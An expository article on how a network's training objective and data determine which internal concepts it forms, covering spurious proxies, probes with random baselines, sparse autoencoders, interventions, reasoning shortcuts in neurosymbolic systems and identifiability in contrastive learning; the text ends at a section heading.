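# How the choice of training objective determines which internal concepts a network forms

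## Objectives, concepts and how a concept is found in a network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, its weights, arranged in layers. An image or a passage of text enters as a list of numbers, each layer turns the list it receives into a new one, and the last list is the output, such as a score for each possible label or a probability for each possible next word. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a single number, the *objective* or *loss*, which usually depends only on the outputs. Nobody specifies what the layers in between should compute, yet researchers find parts of trained networks that respond to recognisable things, such as the fronts of cars or a particular idiom. People who design objectives need to know how much the choice of objective determines these internal concepts, as do people who judge whether a network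 that scores well does so for the right reason.

### From a loss to a hidden layer

Take a classifier that receives a photograph $x$ and returns $p$, the probability that it shows a waterbird. The label $y$ is 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird. The usual loss for one photograph is the cross-entropy, which equals $-\log p$ if $y=1$ and $-\log(1-p)$ if $y=0$. It is close to zero when the classifier is confidently right and grows without limit as the classifier becomes confidently wrong. The average over the training set is $L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. Gradient descent works out how $L$ would change under a tiny change to each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers $L$:

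$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Training repeats the step many thousands of times, usually on a small batch of examples each time.

The weights of a hidden layer get their share of the correction through the chain rule of calculus, in a procedure called backpropagation. Suppose the network has one hidden layer, $z = Wx$, and a score $s = w \cdot z$, which a squashing function (the sigmoid) turns into $p$. Real networks put a nonlinear function between layers; it adds a factor to the formulas and leaves the point unchanged. For one photograph,

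$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = p-y, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = (p-y)\,w, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = (p-y)\,w\,x^{\top}.$$

The error at the output, $p-y$, passes back to each hidden unit in proportion to that unit's weight in the score, and each of the unit's incoming weights then changes in proportion to the input it carries. So after the step, a hidden unit that already raises the waterbird score will respond more strongly to whatever was in the waterbird photograph, including both the webbed feet and the pond. The update contains an error, an input and the current weights, but no term for the property the designer had in mind. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that if two internal features lower the loss by the same amount, the training signal favours neither.

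A network's *representation* of an input is the pattern of activations it produces for that input, usually at one layer. A *concept* is a property of the input that a representation may encode, such as "waterbird" or "agrees with the user". A *feature* is a neuron, or a direction in activation space, that responds to a concept.

The same weights are often trained on several objectives in sequence, and language models are the main case. The first stage, *pretraining*, is by far the largest. Its loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text in a very large corpus, usually without human labels. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains the model to imitate example responses. The next stage trains the model on preferences. In one version, developers train a separate network, the *reward model*, on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use reinforcement learning to shift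 the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Another version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and computes a loss from the pairs themselves. Many developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems or code with tests. Each stage after the first starts from the representation that the previous stage produced, so later objectives act on concepts that earlier ones formed.

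### Waterbirds, landbirds and their backgrounds

Waterbirds is a standard benchmark for classifiers that are right for the wrong reason. Each picture combines a bird from one image collection with a landscape from another. Most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. Fel and colleagues built a stricter version in which all 2,066 training birds have their usual background, and tested on other birds, each shown once on land and once on water.

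The designer wants a network that classifies photographs by the bird, so the kind of bird is the *intended concept*. The background is a *proxy*, a different property that fits the training signal as well or nearly as well. When the proxy and the intended concept agree on every training example, as in the stricter version, they are *perfectly confounded*. Let one input $b$ be $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and let another input $g$ be $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. The formulas above give the hidden weights on $b$ the gradient $(p-y)\,w\,b$ and those on $g$ the gradient $(p-y)\,w\,g$. Since $b=g$ on every photograph, the two gradients are identical at every step. Real pixels are not separated into a bird input and a background input, and one concept may be much easier for a network to extract than the other, but the labels do not help determine which one it uses. Ordinary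 training on these pictures left one strong image model at 51.6 percent accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background, where random guessing would score 50 percent.

When such a classifier fails, it may have lost all information about the bird, or it may carry that information in full in its hidden layers and still compute its answer from the background. Researchers therefore distinguish what a network encodes from what it uses. A concept is *encoded* if someone can read it from the representation, and *relied on* if changing the concept changes the output. Fel and colleagues give the example of a network that screens résumés. It may represent the applicant's gender, but the employer requires only that the decision does not depend on it. Some networks even have to encode the thing their designers worry about, since a chatbot that refuses harmful requests must have some way to recognise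 harm.

The right remedy depends on whether a network fails to encode a concept or encodes it without using it. A classifier that encodes the bird but doesn't use it may need little more than a new last layer, while one that never encoded the bird needs a different objective or different training data. The choice of measurement method also depends on this distinction, because most available methods measure only encoding.

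### Linear probes, and why they need an untrained network beside them

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the activations of a frozen network. To look for the background in the bird classifier, one would collect pictures with a water background and pictures with a land background, run each through the network, save the activations at a layer, and fit

$$g(z) = v\cdot z + b$$

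so that $g$ is positive for water and negative for land. The score that counts is the accuracy on pictures that played no part in the fitting. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) applies this routine to language models, with a probe at every layer to see where a concept appears.

High accuracy shows that the concept is encoded at that layer in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Low accuracy doesn't show that the concept is absent, because it may be encoded in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Fel and colleagues found an example among their bird classifiers, where a linear probe classified the background barely better than chance and a nonlinear probe classified it almost perfectly.

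High probe accuracy also doesn't establish that training put the concept there. Before training, a network's weights are random, so it computes a random function of its input. A random function with many outputs preserves most of the information in its input, and a probe can often use that information. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) used linear probes to recover properties such as polarity, size and drug-likeness from the activations of SynFlowNet, a network that builds candidate drug molecules out of known chemical reactions. The same probes recovered every property about equally well from a randomly initialised network of identical architecture, with the score for drug-likeness within 0.005 of the trained network's. The information came from how atoms are represented in the input, and training the policy had added almost nothing that a probe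 could detect.

Training sometimes raises probe accuracy well above the untrained baseline. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports probes for 164 concepts in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Median accuracy was 0.653 on the untrained network, against 0.50 for probes with shuffled labels, and at least 0.998 on every trained checkpoint, so most of the accuracy above chance came from training. But 31 concepts probed at a different place in the same untrained network already had a median of 0.802, so the right baseline to subtract depends on where the network is probed and cannot be guessed in advance.

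The same experiment shows a second difficulty in comparing objectives. Probe accuracy had already reached its ceiling at the first trained checkpoint, and at least 145 of the 164 concepts scored 0.99 or above for the rest of training, so it could not be used to rank concepts, layers or checkpoints. Two networks trained on different objectives may well both score 0.99 on a concept and still differ greatly in how they represent it.

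*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues generally for random baselines. The title alludes to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found regions predictive of social emotions in a dead fish. The paper shows that a probe can predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a language model with random weights. It proposes treating the randomised network as a null hypothesis and reporting only what exceeds it. Milder baselines, such as a network with a single randomised block or a half-trained checkpoint, can help measure what a particular part of the network or period of training contributed.

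An older worry is that the probe learns the concept from its labels, even when the network barely represents it. *What are They Thinking?* uses two checks for this. The first replaces the activations with random vectors, which should make accuracy collapse. The second compresses the activations to fewer and fewer dimensions, which leaves the probe fewer weights to learn with. If accuracy hardly falls, the concept was already in the network's representation.

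None of these controls tests whether the model relies on what the probe detects. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on this. It traces which components of a language model feed a probe's score and which feed the model's output, and finds that the two sets overlap only partly. Switching off the components that fed only the probe made its score collapse, but the output never changed in three of four settings and changed in a quarter of cases in the fourth. Switching off the components that fed only the output changed the output every time and barely moved the probe's score. In both experiments, the probe's score was therefore a poor guide to the model's behaviour.

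### The difference of means

A simpler way to get a direction for a concept is to average the activations over examples that have it, average them over examples that lack it, and subtract:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}[z \mid \text{water}] - \mathbb{E}[z \mid \text{land}], \qquad v = \delta / \lVert\delta\rVert$$

A probe finds the direction that best detects the concept, whereas this *difference of means* finds the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. Suppose one neuron's activation is $c+n$, where $c$ is the concept and $n$ is something irrelevant, such as the brightness of the picture, and a second neuron's activation is just $n$. The best probe subtracts the second neuron from the first and recovers $c$ exactly, so it puts a large weight on a neuron that does not respond to the concept. The difference of means puts all its weight on the first neuron, provided the groups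 with and without the concept have equal average brightness. The direction of change is the more useful one for changing the concept inside the network or penalising its use, and Fel and colleagues found that the difference of means did better for that purpose than the probes they tried.

The direction this method finds depends heavily on the examples. In the perfectly confounded training set, subtracting the average landbird picture from the average waterbird picture gives a direction that mixes bird and background, and no amount of such data can separate them. Fel and colleagues therefore estimated their background direction from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, so that everything about the bird cancels in the subtraction. Most real concepts don't allow such pairs. The means of any two groups of examples will also differ somewhat, so a direction counts as evidence only if it separates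 examples that were not used to compute the averages. The length of $\delta$ is a poor guide to importance, since simple concepts tend to take up more of a representation than complex ones that matter just as much to the output.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and differences of means can find only what someone thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* produces a list of candidate features without being given a list of concepts. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features out of many. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the common form:

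$$f(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(z - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat z = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(z) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert z - \hat z\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(z)\rVert_1$$

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $f(z)$ is much longer than $z$ (Stevens and colleagues use 24,576 entries), and each entry has its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is a direction in the original space of activations. The first term of the loss measures how badly the features rebuild the activation. The second adds up the sizes of the active features, so training drives most of them to zero on any given input. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Some versions drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest features. To name a feature, people look at the inputs that activate it most strongly. In a network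 that classifies birds, one feature might be active on blue plumage and little else.

A feature with a convincing name shows that the activations contain a direction that is rarely active and that coincides with the named concept on the inputs someone inspected. This is weak evidence about what training produced. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists sparse autoencoders among the methods that give apparently interpretable features on transformers with random weights, so they need the same baseline as probes. The autoencoder also has its own training objective, which does not determine a unique set of features. When A S and colleagues retrained theirs on the same SynFlowNet activations from different random starts, only a small subset of the directions recurred each time. If a feature appears in one network but not in another, the first possibility to rule out is that a second autoencoder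 trained on the first network would also have missed it. As with the probe, none of this shows whether the network relies on the feature.

### Changing a feature and watching the output

To test reliance, one has to change something. With the bird pictures this is possible at the input: show the same bird on the other background and see whether the label flips. For most concepts no such clean swap exists, and researchers change the representation instead. Stevens and colleagues encode an activation $z$ as features, note the reconstruction error $e = z - \hat z$, alter one feature, decode, add $e$ back, and let the rest of the network run on the result. Adding the error back matters. The autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly, and without this correction the output might change for that reason alone. With it, everything cancels except the edit. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and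 goes from $f_i$ to $f_i'$, the new activation is

$$z' = z + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i .$$

The intervention is a shift along one direction, and a direction from a difference of means works equally well. One can delete the concept's coordinate by subtracting $(v\cdot z)\,v$, or replace it with the coordinate from another picture. Stevens and colleagues altered features for bird markings in this way, and the predicted species changed as they expected.

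In the last layer of a classifier, we can calculate exactly how much the score relies on an encoded concept. The score is $s = w\cdot z + b$, so moving $z$ a distance $\alpha$ along the concept's direction $v$ changes the score by $\alpha\,(w\cdot v)$. If $w$ is perpendicular to $v$, the score does not depend on the concept, even if a probe can read it accurately from $z$.

If editing along a direction changes the output, the network relies on that direction, at that layer, for the inputs tested. Linking the direction to a concept takes separate evidence, because editing along a direction that mixes bird and background changes both. The conclusion also depends on which output is measured. A S and colleagues switched off single autoencoder features and found effects on the matching probe roughly 8 to 23 times as large as on the other probes. They did not rerun the molecule generator, SynFlowNet,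 so it remains unknown whether it would have built different molecules.

An unchanged output is harder to interpret because large networks contain redundant pathways, and when an experimenter cuts one, another may compensate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the central weakness of causal methods, because when several mechanisms can each produce the same behaviour, many incompatible explanations pass the test. The paper cites work in which causal analyses also produced explanations for random networks. Still, interventions are the only one of the four tools that gives evidence about whether a network relies on a concept, and a change in output under a well-isolated edit is considerably better evidence than a probe score.

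### Single neurons or directions

All of this treats a feature as a direction in the space of activations. A single neuron is a special case, the direction along one coordinate axis. If concepts lined up with these axes, nobody would need a second network to find them, but for some years most researchers thought they did not. Anthropic (2023) stated the standard view, with the example of a neuron in an early vision model that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Researchers proposed using sparse autoencoders to separate these concepts.

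Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged that view in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, finding that descriptions of a computation based on a language model's neurons are as sparse as those based on autoencoders. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B roughly 90 percent of these halves have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. On this account, much of what looked like an arbitrary mixture grew from a starting pattern. One neuron, for example, first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend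 on what counts as "one thing", which is a large caveat.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) avoids some of that difficulty by looking at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron is active for two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John". By this measure, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, so even when a neuron is readable, the concept it contributes may not be located in that neuron alone.

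The dispute is unresolved. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), concedes that some neurons are mixed. It reports that removing the weakest 92.2 percent of a model's neuron activations raises its loss by only 2.9 percent, which would leave few neurons to read on any input. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), repeated the measurement on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word). The number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest, which is a lot to read even if each neuron is clean.

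Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed a single direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks depending on how strongly it is added. Hewitt optimised the direction to do this, so the experiment shows that such directions can exist but not how common they are. It is still a good reason to keep interventions within the range of activations that ordinary inputs produce, and to test several strengths before naming a direction after a concept.

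The two approaches seem to be good at different practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), single neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which can combine evidence from many neurons.

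## Work out what the objective leaves undecided

Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions all need a trained network. Before training, a designer can already answer part of the question of which concepts a network will form, because the objective and the dataset together determine which networks have equal loss. If some of those networks use the intended concept and others use a proxy, the designer can't tell from a low loss which kind training has produced.

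When a loss depends only on the outputs, any two networks that give the same outputs on the training examples have the same loss, whatever their hidden layers compute. Minimising the loss therefore narrows the choice to a set,

$$\mathcal S=\{\theta : L(\theta)=\min_{\theta'}L(\theta')\},$$

and gives no reason to prefer one member over another.

Some differences within the set are harmless. Suppose a network has one hidden layer $z=Wx$ and a score $s=w\cdot z$. Replacing $W$ with $AW$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix, and $w$ with $(A^{-1})^{\top}w$ leaves every score unchanged. Each hidden unit now responds to a mixture of what the old units responded to, but together they carry the same information, and a linear probe would do equally well on them. Other differences matter, such as whether a network trained on the perfectly confounded photographs classifies by the bird or by the background.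 A concept is *identifiable* if every network in the set represents it, up to the differences we have chosen to ignore. Otherwise the objective and the data leave it *underdetermined*.

### Reading digits from their sums

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, give an example small enough to count by hand. A network receives two images of handwritten digits and outputs which digits they show, and a fixed rule adds the two numbers. Researchers call a system of this kind *neurosymbolic*, because a neural network supplies the concepts for a set of logical or arithmetic rules. Every training pair shows either a 2 and an 8, with the label 10, or a 0 and a 6, with the label 6. The labels give only the sums. If $p(a,b\mid x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to reading the pair $x$ as $a$ and $b$, a common loss for a pair with sum $y$ is

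$$-\log \sum_{a+b=y} p(a,b\mid x).$$

The loss is zero when all the probability lies on readings with the right sum. Nine readings add up to 10, from 1 + 9 to 9 + 1, and seven add up to 6, from 0 + 6 to 6 + 0. The two kinds of pair have no digit in common, so any reading of one can be combined with any reading of the other. This gives 9 × 7 = 63 combinations with zero loss, only one of which is intended. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's illustration, the network reads both the 2 and the 8 as 5, and both the 0 and the 6 as 3. Further training on such pairs would not correct this, since the gradient is already zero.

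Requiring different digits to get different readings still leaves 32 of the 63 combinations. A digit label on one image from each pair determines all the readings. If the network must read the 2 as 2 and the 0 as 0, it must read their partners as 8 and 6. Adding two more kinds of sum, 2 + 2 = 4 and 0 + 0 = 0, would have the same effect without digit labels, provided the network reads each image separately and in the same way.

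The 62 unintended combinations are *reasoning shortcuts*. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a system that predicts labels accurately and follows its rules but gets the concepts wrong. One example is a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light still stops whenever it should, so its accuracy on the training task is perfect. The error becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network in an ambulance, under a new rule that allows it to cross red lights in an emergency.

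### When labels determine the concepts

Digit sums are a case of a general result. Write $g$ for the true concepts in an input, $\beta$ for the rule that turns concepts into a label, and $\alpha(g)$ for the concepts that the network reports. If two different combinations of concepts lead to the same label, a network flexible enough to report one in place of the other can still fit the labels perfectly. Marconato and colleagues review proofs that this remains true with an infinite amount of noiseless data. They also give a formula for the number of shortcuts that commit to a single reading of each combination. Restricted to the combinations that occur in training, it is

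$$\#\{\alpha : \beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\}-1.$$

The subtraction removes the intended mapping, $\alpha(g)=g$. A designer can lower the count by changing the rule, the training data, the set of mappings the architecture can learn, or the loss, which defines a perfect fit.

The rule that computes the label from the concepts has the most obvious effect. If the concepts are two bits $a$ and $b$, the label $2a+b$ determines both, because it has a different value for each of the four combinations. The label "$a$ or $b$" has the same value for three of the four, so it doesn't distinguish those three. Architecture can matter just as much. Suppose the label records whether the two bits differ. Each label value comes from two combinations, so a network that reads both bits jointly can learn $2^2\times 2^2=16$ mappings that fit the labels, of which 15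 are shortcuts. If the network instead applies the same function to each bit separately, the only shortcut is to swap 0 and 1 everywhere.

Ordinary digit addition, with every pair of digits in the training data, has no shortcuts for a network that reads each image separately. Two images of the digit $d$ have the sum $2d$, so a function that gives both the same reading must read them as $d$. A network that reads the pair jointly could still, for example, swap the left and right digits.

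Changing the loss removes some shortcuts and leaves others. For example, the loss could include a second network's error in rebuilding the images from the reported concepts. This would penalise a network that labels both 2 and 5 as 4, but not one that consistently swaps 0 and 1, because a swap loses no information.

Marconato and colleagues report that if the count is zero, any system that fits the labels perfectly has the right concepts. The theorem assumes that each input determines its concepts, that each combination of concepts determines one label, and that the system cannot become more certain of a label by spreading probability across combinations that imply different labels. The last condition holds for the common probabilistic systems.

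Small details can decide whether any wrong mappings fit the labels. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, use a benchmark with the digits 0 to 4 and only four kinds of sum: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The labels determine how the network must read 0 and 1, but it can read 2, 3 and 4 correctly, or as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. Both wrong mappings give two digits the same reading, so requiring different digits to get different readings would be enough here to make the concepts identifiable.

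In other cases that requirement fails. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, consider the digits 0 to 3 with two sums, 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. Eight one-to-one mappings satisfy both sums. Labelling the 0 leaves two, and labelling the 1 as well leaves only the intended one. They also show that it isn't enough to check whether the network could confuse two concepts. If three symbols stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require only that each is one more than the last, with 0 following 2, then swapping any two symbols breaks the rules, but shifting all three by one or two places does not.

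Even when the labels would not prevent a shortcut, a trained network may not have one, and the frequency varies widely. On a digit-addition benchmark with a restricted set of digit pairs, Andolfi and Giunchiglia found that four standard neurosymbolic systems identified between 3 and 13 percent of the digits correctly, roughly the same as guessing. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, found very few shortcuts on a set of arithmetic tasks that included multiplication. Trained models reached the right answer from the wrong digits 94 times in 40,000 evaluations, and the product was zero every time. Anything times zero is zero, so the label cannot correct a misreading of the other digit. When Xu altered the rule so that 7 behaved as zero had, all the shortcuts occurred with 7 instead. Xu observed 9.4 such cases per training run, while random misreadings at the models' own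 error rates would have produced 6.2, so training produced more of them than chance would. The architecture also allowed alternative readings for twelve other answers, but no model used any of them.

### An optimal contrastive encoder can ignore any feature

Many pretraining objectives use no labels, so there is no rule to invert. The same problem arises in a different form. A *contrastive objective* trains an encoder $f$ to give similar representations to matched inputs and dissimilar ones to unmatched inputs. For images, the match $x^+$ is usually a second altered copy of the same picture, perhaps with a different crop or different colours, and the unmatched inputs $x^-_1,\dots,x^-_m$ are other pictures. The most common version is the InfoNCE loss:

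$$\mathcal L(f)=\mathbb E\left[-\log\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{m}e^{f(x)\cdot f(x_i^-)/\tau}}\right]$$

Each representation has length 1, so it lies on a sphere, and the dot product of two representations is the cosine of the angle between them. The fraction is the probability that the encoder assigns to the true match among $m+1$ candidates. The constant $\tau$, called the temperature, controls how much the most similar unmatched pictures dominate the sum.

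As the number of unmatched pictures grows, the loss approaches the following expression, apart from constants:

$$\frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb E\,\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert^2+\mathbb E_{x^+}\log \mathbb E_{x^-}\,e^{f(x^+)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau}$$

The first term is zero when matched pictures have identical representations. The second is lowest when the representations spread evenly over the sphere. Neither term depends on which property of the picture produces the even spread.

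In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) formalized this as a theorem, which says that for any feature there is one encoder that *suppresses* it and another that *distinguishes* it, and both reach the lowest possible loss. An encoder suppresses a feature if its representations have the same distribution whatever the feature's value, and distinguishes the feature if inputs with different values land in regions that do not overlap. The theorem assumes that pictures come from several independent features, each spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the encoder's output. It also assumes that the alterations never make two different pictures look the same, that the number of unmatched pictures is unlimited, and that the encoder can be practically any function.

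Suppose the features are colour and shape, matched pictures share both, and the values of each feature are spread evenly over the sphere. An encoder that outputs only the colour then gives matched pictures identical representations and covers the sphere evenly. Both terms of the loss are as low as they can be, although the representation contains nothing about shape. An encoder that outputs only the shape does equally well. So if a contrastive encoder ignores shape, more training may not help.

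Robinson and colleagues also tested whether encoders with a lower loss tend to have better representations. They trained 33 encoders with different settings on synthetic pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture, then fitted a linear classifier for each feature. Encoders with a lower loss did better on colour but worse on shape and texture, and a smaller experiment with digits overlaid on photographs showed a similar conflict. The loss therefore can't be used to measure whether a representation contains a particular concept, although these correlations across training settings don't show that lowering the loss caused the worse results on shape and texture.

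A companion theorem describes a case in which the objective does determine whether a feature is kept. If all the pictures in each comparison, matched and unmatched, share a feature such as colour, then every optimal encoder suppresses that feature. The encoder has to spread the red pictures evenly over the sphere, and the blue pictures too, so the distribution of representations cannot depend on colour. The choice of pairs is therefore part of the objective, and it can either force an encoder to discard a concept or leave undecided whether it does.

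Even more encoders are almost optimal. In *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) took the best encoder with a small number of output dimensions, which must discard information about the picture, and padded its output with zeros. Padding doesn't change any dot product, so the loss stays the same and the gradient remains zero. The best possible loss hardly improves beyond about 200 dimensions, so an encoder that leaves many of its dimensions unused can score close to the optimum. Li and colleagues conclude that training is likely to get stuck at such points. Their proof doesn't establish this, because the points could be saddle points, from which gradient descent can often escape.

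### When contrastive learning recovers the factors behind the data

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved what looks like the opposite result. Imagine that each picture comes from a list of underlying factors $z$, such as the position of an object and the direction of the light, through some unknown process $x=g(z)$. Under their assumptions, an encoder that minimises an InfoNCE loss inverts that process and recovers all of the factors, up to a rotation or reflection:

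$$f(g(z))=Rz$$

The central version of the theorem assumes that the factors are spread evenly over a sphere, that different settings of the factors always produce different pictures, and that the encoder's output has as many dimensions as the factors. The matched picture comes from factors $z^+$, drawn with probability proportional to $e^{\kappa\, z\cdot z^+}$, so small changes from the original factors $z$ are more likely than large ones. The loss is lowest when the encoder's similarities reproduce these probabilities exactly. With the temperature set to $1/\kappa$, this means $f(x)\cdot f(x^+)=z\cdot z^+$ for every possible pair. The encoder then preserves all the angles between points on the sphere, so its output matches the factors up to rotation and reflection.

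The two theorems are compatible because they assume different kinds of matched pairs. Robinson and colleagues assume that matched pictures agree exactly on every feature, so any one feature is enough to recognise a match. Zimmermann and colleagues assume that matched pictures differ a little in every factor, and the odds of a match depend on all of the differences together. An encoder that dropped one factor would get those odds wrong and have a higher loss. Robinson and colleagues also assume several features that could each fill the output sphere alone, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues assume factors that fill it only jointly.

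Real image pairs fit neither description. Cropping changes an object's position greatly but not its species, and nobody knows how many factors underlie a collection of photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues report that their findings held in experiments even when the data severely violated their assumptions. Suppression may therefore not be inevitable, but the experiments on colour, shape and texture give equally good reason not to count on recovery. For a given concept, checking how the pairs were made is more informative than asking which theorem is closer to the truth in general.

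### Why unlabelled data cannot name the factors

Even where the factors are recoverable, the rotation $R$ remains undecided. The same kind of ambiguity affects *disentangling*, the popular goal of learning a representation with a separate coordinate for each independent factor. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that this ambiguity makes disentangling impossible from unlabelled data alone. Disentangling also requires *inductive biases* in both the model and the dataset, meaning preferences among solutions that do not come from the data.

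Suppose pictures vary in brightness $z_1$ and size $z_2$, two independent factors that each follow a standard normal distribution. A scatter plot of the two is a round cloud, and a round cloud looks the same after any rotation. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2},$$

and these are also independent and standard normal. If a process $g$ makes pictures from brightness and size, another process can make exactly the same pictures, equally often, from $u_1$ and $u_2$, by first undoing the rotation. Someone who has only the pictures cannot tell which pair of factors is the real one, however many pictures they collect. Yet a change in brightness alone changes both $u_1$ and $u_2$, so a representation built on these coordinates is completely entangled. The argument doesn't depend on the normal distribution. For other independent continuous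 factors, one can stretch each factor until it is normal, rotate, and reverse the stretching.

Locatello and colleagues found the same obstacle in practice. The methods they tested enforced the properties their losses encouraged, but there seemed to be no way to identify the well-disentangled models without some supervision. Greater disentanglement also did not appear to reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks, so this failure matters less than it sounds.

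A rotation makes no difference to a linear probe or a difference of means, but it matters a great deal to anyone who reads neurons one at a time. If neurons in language models mostly have one job each, as Cammarata argues, then a loss on the outputs cannot be the whole explanation, and the architecture or the training process must also contribute. The nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately is an obvious candidate, because it makes the neurons' axes different from all other directions.

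### How to list the proxies that remain

A designer can apply these results to a particular objective and dataset as follows.

1. Write down everything that enters the loss, including how the pairs are chosen if the objective is contrastive. Names have no effect. The driving rule contains the words "pedestrian" and "red light", but exchanging them changes no label.

2. List properties of the input that might stand in for the intended concept. Useful places to look are the metadata, the way people collected the examples, and the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in an existing network trained on similar data. This step depends most on judgement, and the list will be incomplete.

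3. Count how often each property occurs with and without the intended concept. If the two always occur together, as in the stricter version of Waterbirds, the labels cannot exclude the proxy. Rare exceptions help less than they seem to. If a proxy agrees with a balanced label on 95 percent of the examples in each class, a classifier that uses only the proxy can reach an average cross-entropy of about 0.20, compared with 0.69 for guessing. A large network can then memorise the exceptions and bring its training loss close to zero while it still relies on the proxy for everything else. Such a proxy should stay on the list.

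4. For a contrastive objective, check each property within the pairs. A property that matched inputs share and unmatched inputs usually don't, such as the overall colour of a picture, may be enough to recognise matches, and can therefore crowd out the intended concept. If the alterations change a property at random, encoding it only pushes matched inputs apart, so an optimal encoder will tend to drop it. It is worth checking that the intended concept isn't in that position, or constant across all the inputs in each comparison.

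5. If the concepts have a limited number of values and a known rule connects them to the labels, let a computer list the alternatives. Takemura and colleagues write the rule and the training combinations as constraints, exclude the intended mapping, and have a logic solver return every other mapping that fits. The problem is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. For larger tasks, Marconato and colleagues recommend a tool called countrss, which estimates the number of shortcuts without listing them. Each concept should keep its own set of values. Xu found that padding the values of colour, shape, material and size to a common length made a symmetry test classify 90.91 percent of pairs of solutions as impossible to explain by relabelling, when the correct figure was zero.

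6. Train several networks from different random starts until all of them fit the labels, then compare their answers on inputs where the intended concept and the proxies disagree. Marconato and colleagues suggest a similar comparison of the concepts that the networks report. If networks with equally low loss disagree, the objective has left something undecided, possibly a property that nobody put on the list. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the networks may have learned the same proxy.

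7. For each proxy that remains, look for the cheapest example or label that would exclude it. When the alternatives are countable, there is a lower limit on the number of concept labels. With $k$ shortcuts and $r$ possible values for each concept, Takemura and colleagues show that it takes at least $\log_r(k+1)$ labels, rounded up, to single out the intended mapping. For the 62 shortcuts and ten digits of the addition example, that is two labels, one for each kind of pair. A simple way to choose them is to take any remaining shortcut, label a concept that it gets wrong, remove every mapping that the label contradicts, and repeat.

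## Predict which of the equally good solutions training will find

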